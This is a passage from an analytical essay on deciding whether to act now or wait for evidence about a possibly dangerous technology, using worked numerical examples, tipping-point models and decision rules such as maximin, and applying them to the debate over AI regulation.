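Even when monitoring shows no warning signs, theory and experiment can establish some dangers, as they did for nuclear weapons. But if no analysis, experiment or similar case could settle the matter in advance, a government that waits for conclusive evidence has in effect chosen never to intervene.

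### Learning from silence

While a government waits, it usually sees neither harm nor evidence of danger. Their absence is some evidence of safety if a dangerous technology would probably have produced one or the other by now.

Of 1,000 technologies like the one in the short-horizon version, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Within two years, about 52 of the dangerous ones would have caused the harm, and evidence would have exposed another 26 before they could. The remaining 22 would have shown no sign of danger, and neither would the 900 harmless ones. A technology that has shown no sign of danger after two years therefore has a 22 in 922 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4 percent, down from 10 percent at the start.

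In general, if the prior probability of danger is p, the posterior after t years of silence is

p e^(−(λ+h)t) / (p e^(−(λ+h)t) + 1 − p).

In the long-horizon version, two years without evidence or harm lower the probability only to 6.2 percent. The evidence is just as likely to have appeared by then, but the absence of harm is much less reassuring, because even a dangerous technology would probably not have caused any yet.

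In the short-horizon version, most of the reassurance comes from the harm not having occurred. Seeing nothing for two years would have lowered the probability to 3.9 percent if only the harm could have appeared, compared with 6.3 percent if only the evidence could have. When the government starts to wait, it accepts a 5.2 percent chance of losing 50 units within two years in order to get this reassurance.

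Silence can also change the best decision. At 2.4 percent, waiting longer has an expected cost of about 0.81, less than the 1 unit that intervening costs. A government that should have intervened at the start may therefore be right to keep waiting after two years of silence. This does not make its original decision to wait a good one, because harm could easily have occurred during those two years.

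If neither harm nor evidence could have appeared within the two years, their absence leaves the probability of danger at 10 percent. For example, two years of good health are no evidence against a poison that takes 30 years to act and that nobody can detect sooner. More often, harm or evidence could have appeared during only part of the period. If nothing could have appeared in the first year, only the second year counts as evidence of safety, and the probability falls to 5 percent. Similarly, the absence of harm or warning signs from an early, weak version of a technology is poor evidence that a later, more powerful version is safe.

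### When a catastrophe may already be under way

The absence of visible harm is harder to interpret when people can set off a harm long before they see it. Many natural systems have tipping points, or thresholds beyond which they change abruptly. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, give the example of a shallow lake, where nutrients build up slowly until the clear water turns murky. Reversing such a change may require going back well past the original threshold, and some changes are permanent.

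The effects of crossing the threshold may also appear only after a long delay. The world may have passed the point in the 1970s at which much of the Greenland ice sheet will eventually melt, or it may not reach that point for years, and nobody can yet tell which. Liski and Salanié (2026) model decisions made under this kind of delay in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*.

In one model, a planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people with an infection. Raising the stock brings benefits, but once it passes a threshold, a catastrophe becomes inevitable and occurs after a random delay, with a constant hazard rate h. The planner has only a probability distribution for the threshold and never observes the crossing, only the catastrophe, so the in-time probability is zero.

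Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on a frozen lake. The skater enjoys going faster and farther from the shore, but the ice gets thinner. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, which occurs later, when the ice breaks. The skater cannot undo the crack, but the accident will do less damage closer to the shore. Likewise, the planner can reduce the damage by lowering the stock before the catastrophe occurs.

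#### The legacy of the past

The planner's main question is whether earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that they have, given that no catastrophe has occurred so far. If F is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest stock ever reached, and s is the probability of surviving until now, the legacy is

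π = 1 − (1 − F)/s.

The legacy depends on when people took risks as well as how large the risks were. Suppose a society raised its stock to a new high, with a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If it did cross, the catastrophe would follow after an average of ten years. After one year without a catastrophe, the legacy is still 18 percent. It falls to 8 percent after ten such years and to about 1 percent after thirty.

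This applies only if the society stops at that level. Each new high level adds to the legacy, and any catastrophe it may have triggered has had little time to occur. A given period without catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of safety during rapid growth than after growth has stopped.

Earlier economic models usually covered one of two extremes. Some treated the catastrophe as certain to arrive eventually, which amounts to a legacy of 1, and were used to study how to prepare for it. In others, the catastrophe struck as soon as the stock crossed the threshold, so the legacy was always 0, and if no catastrophe had happened yet, every level reached so far was safe. Liski and Salanié's model covers both extremes and the cases between them.

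#### Two targets

The best policy depends on how two stock levels compare. The planner would stop raising the stock at Q_E if it were certain that no catastrophe was under way, and would aim for Q_D if it were certain that one was. Let B be the net benefit of raising the stock slightly, leaving catastrophes aside, and let r be the discount rate. D is the damage a catastrophe would do at the current stock, D′ is how much a slightly higher stock would add to that damage, and η is the chance that the slight increase crosses a threshold that still lies ahead. Then

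- at Q_E, B = h/(h + r) × ηD,
- at Q_D, B = h/(h + r) × D′.

The planner at Q_E worries about triggering a catastrophe, while the planner at Q_D worries about making an approaching one worse. The damage comes later, so the factor h/(h + r) discounts it.

#### When a larger legacy leads to fatalism

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers cases in which Q_E is lower than Q_D and the stock starts out low. This happens when the damage depends little on the stock, so lowering the stock would not help much. The planner then lets the stock rise, never reduces it, and stops somewhere between Q_E and Q_D. If it stops in finite time, or only approaches its final level, that level satisfies

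B = h/(h + r) × [(1 − π)ηD + πD′].

A larger legacy gives more weight to D′, which is small here, so the planner stops at a higher level. The planner reasons fatalistically that if a catastrophe is probably coming and little can soften it, they may as well enjoy the benefits until it arrives.

In a pandemic, for example, the stock is the number of infected people, and the catastrophe is the collapse of the health system. In one simulation, the planner values economic activity highly relative to lives. In the model's units, infections begin at 32, Q_E is 50, and Q_D is 110. The more likely it is that earlier infections have already triggered a collapse, the more infections the planner eventually accepts.

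Fatalism can become extreme in a simple carbon-budget model where the total amount that the world can safely emit is unknown. If one more ton of emissions is worth more than the discounted extra damage it would do in a catastrophe, then above a critical legacy the planner emits as much as possible forever and is certain to trigger the catastrophe. This result depends on the benefit and the damage of each ton staying constant. If the damage grew steeply with total emissions, cutting them would make the catastrophe less harmful, and the fatalistic argument would no longer apply.

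#### When a larger legacy leads to early caution

The second theorem covers cases in which Q_D is lower than Q_E because a smaller stock would greatly reduce the damage. A large legacy is then a reason to cut the stock at once. If no catastrophe follows, the legacy shrinks and the planner gradually lets the stock rise back to Q_E, or to the highest level already reached if that was above Q_E. A larger legacy makes the early cuts deeper and longer but does not affect the stock's final level.

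In another pandemic simulation, the planner puts a higher value on lives and starts with 230 infections. If the legacy is above zero, the planner first imposes a complete lockdown. Infections fall, and as time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the rules until infections are back at 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy starts at 0.9 than at 0.1.

A government that follows this policy may appear inconsistent, because it accepts a level of infection it once imposed a lockdown to reduce. Its values are the same, but it has learned that the earlier infections probably did not trigger a collapse. It kept infections low while it learned this, so a collapse during those months would have done less damage.

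If acting now would greatly reduce the damage from a catastrophe, believing that it is too late to prevent it is a reason to act sooner and more strongly. People who believe this often conclude that they should stop trying, but that follows only if acting now would do little to reduce the damage.

#### The Nordic countries in the pandemic

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Nordic countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden, Finland and Norway had similar health systems and values, but Sweden had fairly lenient rules while Finland and Norway acted early and strictly. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only delay the inevitable. Liski and Salanié interpret this as a belief in a large legacy. By late 2022, the three countries had similar levels of exposure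 and immunity, and their excess deaths over three years were comparable.

This explanation does not fit either theorem well, and countries with the same values and health systems should fall under the same one. A larger legacy makes policy more lenient only when Q_E is below Q_D, but it then also raises the level at which infections settle, so the countries should not have converged. They could have converged if Q_D was below Q_E, but then Sweden's belief in a large legacy should have made it stricter than its neighbors. The differences may have had more to do with what each government thought a lockdown could achieve.

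### When later decision makers cannot see the past

The planner in this model knows the whole history of the carbon stock. Real governments change, and new officials may know how much carbon is in the air but not how quickly it built up or what to infer from the absence of a catastrophe.

Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a succession of decision makers in this position. Crossing an unknown threshold permanently raises the hazard rate of a catastrophe, and nobody can reduce the stock or soften the damage. Once the threshold has been crossed, decision makers cannot affect the risk, so they do best to take whatever benefits they can. Restraint is worthwhile only if the threshold may not have been crossed yet. Decision makers who believe it is too late are therefore less cautious, as in Liski and Salanié's fatalistic case.

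In this model, people become more careful as time passes without a catastrophe, because they come to believe that the threshold is probably still ahead. In a revised version of the paper, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) give an example in which the best action would be 2 if its effect on the future did not matter. Someone who knows that the threshold lies ahead starts at 0.59, while someone who is 90 percent sure of having already crossed it starts at 1.85. After about 4.9 units of time without a catastrophe, the second person puts the chance of having crossed it at about 6 percent and acts more cautiously than the one who knew where the threshold was.

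In the worked example, silence weakens the case for intervention because it suggests that the new technology is harmless, which leaves less to prevent. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, it suggests instead that people can still avoid crossing the threshold, so restraint is worth more.

The 2024 version also finds that decision makers who see only the current stock, and not what their predecessors did, all act too cautiously. If they can see their predecessors' actions, they can work out the right beliefs, and the best plan remains stable when one decision maker replaces another.

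Suppose an official is considering a burst of emissions above the expected path. Successors who knew about the burst would think it more likely that the threshold had been crossed and would hold back less, which is the right response if it has been. Successors who know only the stock would not draw this inference, so they would stay cautious even when caution no longer helped. This makes the burst less attractive to the official, who emits less. Because everyone expects low emissions, everyone also believes that the threshold probably lies ahead, which makes the caution seem justified. In Guillouet and Martimort's simulations, this excess caution appears to do society little harm.

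A companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), reaches the opposite result. In its model, each new official starts with the same fixed belief and ignores the years that have passed without a catastrophe. If that belief is too pessimistic, officials tend to assume that it is too late and emit too much early on. A temporary cap on early emissions then improves welfare, at least when the possible later threshold is either near enough or far enough away. If officials are too confident that they haven't crossed the threshold, a minimum level of emissions may be better than a cap.

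The two results differ because the officials lack different information. Those who cannot see past actions are too cautious, while those who ignore past survival are too reckless, so turnover in government can lead to either too much precaution or too little. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons could help by preserving what earlier officials learned. Such an agency would need to record when people took each risk, because no one can infer the timing from the current stock.

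### The response lag

Even evidence that arrives before the harm is useless if there is no time to act on it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates the share of harm that monitoring prevents as d × t × c, where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t is the chance of responding in time, and c is the chance that the response contains the failure. If these are 90, 50 and 80 percent, monitoring prevents 36 percent of the harm. If nobody can respond in time, it prevents none. The formula assumes that monitors catch harmful failures as often as harmless ones. If they catch harmful ones less often, monitoring prevents less harm than the formula gives.

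So far, intervention in the worked example has worked at once. Suppose instead that it takes L years to work, whether the government begins now or after receiving evidence. The evidence must then come at least L years before the harm for the government to act in time, and the chance of that is q × e^(−hL). With a one-year lag, that chance falls from 33 to 20 percent in the short-horizon version.

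An intervention that begins today may also come too late. If p is the probability of danger, the expected saving from acting now instead of waiting is

p(1 − q)e^(−hL)H − (1 − pq)C.

The first part is the extra harm that acting now prevents. The second is the money that waiting saves, since a government that waits pays for the intervention only if evidence of danger arrives.

| Response lag (short horizon) | Chance that evidence comes early enough, if dangerous | Chance that harm comes before an intervention begun today takes effect, if dangerous | Advantage of acting now |
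|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% | 2.37 |
| 1 year | 20% | 39% | 1.06 |
| 2 years | 12% | 63% | 0.26 |
| 3 years | 7% | 78% | −0.22 |

A longer lag reduces the advantage of acting now, even though people often cite slow institutions as a reason to act early. The lag makes both choices worse, but it hurts early action more. A government that acts now loses some protection in every case where the technology is dangerous, while one that waits loses it only in the third of those cases where evidence would have come before the harm. In the rest, waiting would have meant suffering the harm anyway.

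Acting now loses its advantage over waiting when an intervention takes about 2.5 years to take effect. With that lag, a dangerous technology has a 71 percent chance of causing the harm before an intervention begun today takes effect. Waiting becomes slightly better, but only because both options are likely to fail and waiting usually costs less. A government in this position would gain far more from a faster way to intervene.

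Slow institutions are a stronger reason to act early if the delay in intervening will grow, as it may once people depend on the technology. If the government could intervene immediately today but would need a year to do so later, the advantage of acting now would rise from 2.37 to 3.02.

In the long-horizon version, a one-year lag lowers the chance that evidence comes early enough only from 95 to 94 percent, and waiting is still better than acting now by about 0.67.

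The government's response lag also makes the pace of a technology matter, even if research keeps up. If faster development doubles the rates of both harm and evidence, q does not change. But if the government still needs a year to respond, the chance that evidence comes early enough falls from 20 to 12 percent in the short-horizon version.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, among the strongest AI bills so far, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.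 If the pace METR reported holds, task length will double five times in those 18 months, an increase of about 32-fold, on top of any growth while Congress debates the bill. Longer tasks do not translate directly into a higher chance of harm, so these figures do not give a value for h, but they suggest that the regulator would start work with systems far more capable than those lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the bill.

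## Best, average and worst results of postponing

Waiting usually turns out well in the worked example, even in the version where it is the wrong choice. Ignoring the response lag again, waiting costs the government nothing when the technology is harmless, 1 unit when evidence of danger comes first, and 50 units when the harm comes first. The table shows how likely each result is when the in-time probability, q, is 1/3 for the short horizon and 20/21 for the long one. Regret, in the last row, is the cost of a choice minus the lowest cost that any choice could have had, given how things turned out.

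| | Act now | Wait (short horizon) | Wait (long horizon) | Never intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of paying 1 | 100% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Chance of losing 50 | 0% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Best result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median (middle) result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average result | 1 | 3.37 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Worst result | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of doing at least as well as acting now | – | 93.3% | 99.5% | 90% |
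| Largest regret | 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

In the short-horizon version, waiting does at least as well as acting now in 93.3 percent of cases. But on average it costs more than three times as much, because it saves at most 1 unit in those cases and costs 49 units more in the other 6.7 percent. Discounting future losses at 4 percent a year would lower the average cost of waiting only from 3.37 to 3.20 units. In the long-horizon version, the harm comes before the evidence so rarely that waiting costs a third as much as acting now.

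The best, median and worst results of waiting are the same in both versions, so a government that looked only at those three figures could not tell in which version it should wait.

### The break-even rule

Without a response lag, the earlier formula for the expected saving from acting now reduces to a simple rule. Acting now is better on average when

p(1 − q)H > (1 − pq)C.

With the example's numbers, this becomes 5(1 − q) > 1 − 0.1q, which is true when q is below 40/49, or about 82 percent. Waiting is therefore better only if the evidence arrives more than about 4.4 times as fast as the harm.

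In general, waiting is better when the average time to harm, divided by the average time to evidence, is greater than

(pH − C) / ((1 − p)C).

The numerator of this fraction is what the government gains by acting now instead of never intervening. The denominator is the money it can expect to waste on a harmless technology. If pH is less than C, the fraction is negative and waiting is better than acting now, no matter how slowly the evidence arrives. The next table changes one number at a time.

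| Version | In-time probability above which waiting is better | Time to harm divided by time to evidence | Average time to harm, if evidence takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 10%, C = 1, H = 50) | 82% | 4.4 | 18 years |
| Chance of danger is 5% | 61% | 1.6 | 6 years |
| Chance of danger is 20% | 92% | 11.3 | 45 years |
| Harm costs 20 | 53% | 1.1 | 4 years |
| Harm costs 500 | 98% | 54 | 218 years |
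| Intervention costs 2 | 63% | 1.7 | 7 years |
| Intervention costs 4 | 22% | 0.3 | 1 year |

The short-horizon version has a ratio of 0.5, so waiting becomes the better choice if intervention costs 4. The long-horizon version has a ratio of 20, so acting now becomes the better choice if the harm costs 500. Multiplying the harm by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of intervention by ten.

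The rule also gives a break-even probability of danger, C/((1 − q)H + qC), which is about 3 percent for the short horizon and 30 percent for the long one. A government often needs to know only whether the probability of danger is above or below that figure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a similar method, breakeven analysis, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. His example is a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. A regulator who has no idea where the benefits will fall in that range should still go ahead, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, a government that can say only that the chance of danger is between 5 and 20 percent should act now if the horizon is short and wait if it is long. If its range were 1 to 10 percent and the horizon were short, it would need a better estimate.

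### Why a good record can mislead

Suppose a government faces ten unrelated technologies like the one in the short-horizon version and waits every time. It has a 50 percent chance of getting through all ten without a loss, in which case its officials could point to ten successful decisions and savings of nearly 10 units. But waiting ten times costs about 34 units on average, while acting now ten times costs 10.

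Ten waits without a loss are weak evidence that waiting is a good policy. Waiting would break even with acting now if its chance of loss were about 1.8 percent per decision instead of 6.7 percent. A government would need about 160 similar decisions in a row without a loss to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was that low. No government has a record that long with technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

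Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a response to an essay by Scott Alexander, discusses a security guard in a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so the guard stops checking. If there is one noise a night and one robbery every 15 years, the guard is right to assume it's the wind more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the shop is no safer than it would be without a guard.

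A series of harmless results can also make a sound warning look foolish. In an essay by Alexander on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient then dismisses the doctor as a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that if someone warns that something may happen now and it doesn't, the warning is not a failed prediction.

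That is right, but it makes such warnings hard to test. If the doctor had put the chance of death at 50 percent each time, three harmless doses would have been fairly good evidence that the doctor worried too much, since that would happen only one time in eight. If the doctor had said 5 percent, three harmless doses would have been likely. Someone who expects to warn repeatedly should therefore give a probability each time.

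Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists concluded that this was very unlikely, but they also recommended more work on the question. The test went ahead. The people who approved it did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the outcome alone does not show that they decided well.

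Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent chance of human extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the combined chance of extinction would pass 50 percent at the 35th release.

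### Judging by the best case

In both versions of the example, the technology turns out to be harmless nine times out of ten, and intervention would then have been a waste. People often defend waiting on the ground that this may well happen. If that is their whole argument, they are choosing the option with the best possible outcome, a rule that decision theorists call maximax. A government that followed maximax would wait even if the technology was 99 percent likely to be dangerous and the harm would be 5,000 units, because waiting could still result in no loss.

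Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the car. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost any parent would refuse, even though the family arrives early in both the best and the median result.

Maximax is sometimes reasonable, and Sunstein suggests it when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a far better upside. In the worked example, however, waiting has only a slightly better upside and a far worse downside.

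### Maximin and minimax regret

Some decision makers don't believe they can put a credible probability on the danger. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out two rules that do not require one. Under maximin, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, and under minimax regret, the one whose largest possible regret is smallest.

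People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, but the two rules can give different answers. Suppose treatment A will cure between 40 and 60 percent of patients and treatment B between 20 and 90 percent. Maximin favors A because it cures at least 40 percent. Minimax regret favors B because A could cure up to 50 percentage points fewer patients than B, while B could fall short of A by at most 40 points.

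In the worked example, both rules favor acting now. Acting now has a worst result of 1, compared with 50 for waiting, and a largest regret of 1, compared with 49. The rules disagree only when the harm is fairly small. Under maximin, the government acts now whenever H is greater than C, while under minimax regret it acts now only if H is more than twice C.

Both rules also favor acting now in the long-horizon version, even though the average loss from waiting is a third as large. Neither rule uses p or q, so there is no need to estimate them. The serious drawback is that the advice would be the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion and the evidence were almost certain to come first.

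The rules are more useful when a decision maker has several credible models and no good way to rank them, as in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates each policy's regret under each model, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that model, and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, allowing for uncertainty about the models leads to faster cuts. The study also considers minimizing average regret, which is equivalent to minimizing expected cost if both use the same model weights, because the best achievable result under each model does not depend on the policy chosen.

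### The argument for maximin in AI regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published in Lawfare, Tokson (2024) argues that when a new technology creates more than a trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify it well, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. For AI, that means meaningful regulation now instead of a "wait-and-see approach". Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of human extinction, or something equivalent, from advanced AI at 10 percent or more. The figure is a best guess, but governments already regulate other risks, such as pandemics, without precise probabilities.

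Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers. They point out that forecasters have neither past data nor a reliable theory of extinction from AI, like the physics behind estimates of asteroid risk, and so can only guess. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records.

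Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can still have an excellent record on everyday questions, so a good record isn't enough to decide whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring method.

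Tokson answers that people can estimate the risk in parts, by asking how likely it is that someone will build AI far more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will then wipe us out. Each part has relevant precedents, such as the many extinctions that humans have caused. Estimates of 50, 40 and 25 percent for the three parts would give an overall risk of 5 percent.

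This reply weakens the case for maximin. If such estimates are good enough to use, a government can compare expected costs and does not need a rule that ignores probability. If they are not, it is hard to establish that the risk is more than trivial, which Tokson's argument requires. A rough lower limit would solve this problem, but in the short-horizon version, a government confident only that the chance of danger was above 3 percent could justify acting now without maximin.

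Tokson also concedes that regulation could be unjustified if it impedes innovation that would probably do more good than harm. The concession is sensible, but it replaces maximin with a comparison of costs and benefits.

### Objections to maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive under certain conditions. In the later article, Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, could bring as much as $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose as much as $10 million. Under maximin, a country would ban the technology, even though it could easily afford the loss.

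Applied consistently, maximin can also forbid almost everything. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Staying at home carries a tiny chance of catastrophe too, so the rule gives no guidance.

Society also faces many hazards at once. Sunstein imagines a society that cannot estimate the probability of 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes but knows that some less severe, though still very serious, hazards have a 90 percent chance of happening. Under maximin, it would spend so much on preventing the possible catastrophes that it might have nothing left for the likely hazards.

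The rule's defenders do not apply it this widely. Sunstein describes three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using it:

- The decision maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision maker could hardly accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. His example is a choice between an option that pays $100 or gets you shot and an option that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the safer option is better.

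Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic threats, which avoids the street-crossing problem. But Sunstein points out that judging which threats are realistic requires at least a rough idea of their probability. The condition about gains is hard to meet too. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up extraordinary improvements in health, safety and wealth, which few people would regard as unimportant.

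#### When intervention has its own disasters

Acting now is the maximin choice in the worked example because intervening never costs more than 1 unit. Suppose instead that intervening has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a separate disaster that costs 60 units. The average cost of acting now barely changes, but its worst result becomes 61. Waiting has the same worst result, since a government that waits may intervene later. Never intervening has a worst result of 50, so it becomes the maximin choice, even though its average cost is five times that of acting now.

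People disagree about whether intervening in AI could cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about how restrictions would change it. The objection is a good one, but maximin can be applied without that confidence. If extinction is a credible worst case both with and without restrictions, maximin favors neither option, and we have to judge which is more likely to lead to extinction.

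Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, prove that worst-case reasoning can favor inaction. In their model, a policymaker such as a central bank has noisy estimates of its policies' effects. If it has more than one target, such as inflation and unemployment, then under mild conditions the only choice that minimizes the worst expected loss is to ignore the estimates and do nothing. If it also has more than one policy instrument, doing nothing is also the only choice that minimizes maximum regret. The reason is that the policies might be so ineffective at meeting the targets that any response to the data would only add noise.

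Doing nothing ranks higher in their model because its loss is known, while the effects of acting are uncertain. In the worked example, acting now ranks higher because its cost is known and the result of waiting is uncertain. Worst-case rules tend to favor the option with the more predictable downside, and people who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about which option that is.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer a cautious rule to doing nothing. Under this rule, the policymaker acts on the estimates but does less when they are noisy. With a single instrument, the rule's worst expected loss is at most 10.4 percent higher than that of doing nothing, and the rule does far better than doing nothing when the estimates are good. These results apply to choices about how much to do, not to a single all-or-nothing intervention, but they are a good reason not to judge a policy by its worst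 case alone.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Uncertainty can also make people too relaxed. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander criticized an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and coined the phrase "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that a situation will be fine because we cannot predict anything about it.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He concludes that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is a distant possibility. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future that turns out well, so people who think about AI risk for a long time tend to become too pessimistic.

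In the essay, Cowen predicts major disruption along with larger benefits, and supports work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Cowen's main argument against slowing down is that it isn't safe either. Cowen thinks that the unusual calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China might take the lead if America held back. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen also objects that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. This position doesn't depend on thinking that AI is weak. In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), Cowen fully accepted that very powerful AI is possible, while doubting that AGI is a well-defined idea.

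Alexander rejects three ways of arguing from uncertainty to safety, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first is to say that new things have rarely killed everyone, so the base rate is low. But people can choose different base rates, since no major invention has wiped out humanity, whereas more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1 percent chance. But there is no reason to think they are equally likely, and a longer list would make the danger look smaller. The third is to insist that the chance of disaster is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to early claims that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

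These are good objections to treating an unknown probability as low. Alexander suggests that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, which has a similar weakness. Dividing the future into two equally likely parts is as arbitrary as dividing it into a hundred, and Sunstein criticizes the general principle behind Alexander's suggestion for that reason.

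A government can be very unsure of the probability of danger and still have a clear decision. Suppose it gives equal weight to two estimates of that probability, 0.1 percent and 19.9 percent. Acting now and waiting then each have the same expected cost as they would if the government were sure the probability was 10 percent, so being unsure does not by itself favor either option.

Cowen's argument about the alternatives is stronger because it concerns C, the cost of intervention. In the short-horizon version, waiting becomes better once intervention costs more than about 3.4 units. The cost of slowing AI could easily be that high compared with the harm if it meant losing large benefits or letting a dangerous rival take the lead. But these are predictions about the long-term effects of a radical technology, which Cowen says nobody can make, so someone who is agnostic about the dangers of AI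 should be about as agnostic about the dangers of slowing it down.

### When nobody knows how long there is

People can make the same mistake about timing. In a July 2026 interview, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. His median date for transformative AI, defined here as AI capable of taking over the world, is 2038, but his 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a hundred years away. Ord worries that a minister who hears this will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient.

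Ord compares the minister to the leaders of a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and start earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Ord applies the same reasoning to people who refuse any project that might take too long. A five-year project could lose half its expected value because AI might arrive first, and still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. People may feel foolish if the work comes to nothing, but they may still have chosen well.

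The worked example supports Ord's warning. Suppose a government thinks that the short and long horizons are equally likely. Waiting then costs 1.85 on average, the midpoint of 3.37 and 0.33, so acting now is better. Acting now remains better as long as the short horizon is more than 22 percent likely. A government that assumed the long horizon would wait. A government that put the average of the two times to harm, 41 years, into the formula would also wait, because it would estimate the cost of waiting at only 0.54. Averaging the dates gives too low an estimate because almost all of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the harm is two years away.

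## When the evidence exists but is not shared

The worked example has assumed so far that the government intervenes as soon as conclusive evidence of danger appears. In practice, the evidence may stay in a company's files for years, or appear in journals whose readers can't agree on what it means. When several governments have to act together, each may hold back because it doubts that the others will act. In all these cases, the harm can still occur even if the evidence existed well before it.

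### Four kinds of ignorance

Suppose a pesticide is slowly poisoning a river. At first nobody knows, and only research or time can reveal the harm. Then the manufacturer discovers it through its own tests and keeps the results private. Outsiders could spend years repeating that work, so a rule that forces disclosure would help more than another research grant.

Later, both governments know about the poison, but neither is sure what the other knows. The danger is then widely known but not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement could make the danger common knowledge, but it would not help if both governments had read the same published studies and still disagreed about whether the pesticide was harmful.

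The gap between wide knowledge and common knowledge can stop a group that has to act together. Suppose the river recovers only if both countries ban the pesticide. If both do, each gains 2 units. A country that bans it alone loses 3 units' worth of crops and still has a poisoned river. So a country has reason to ban the pesticide only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will too.

Now suppose a scientist confidentially sends both governments proof of the harm. The northern government finds out that the southern one also has the proof, but the southern government thinks that nobody else does. The southern government therefore expects no ban in the north and doesn't impose one itself. The northern government can work this out, so it does nothing either, and the river stays poisoned even though both know that the pesticide is harmful. If the scientist had presented the proof with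 both environment ministers in the room, neither would have learned anything more about the pesticide, but each would have had much better reason to expect the other to act.

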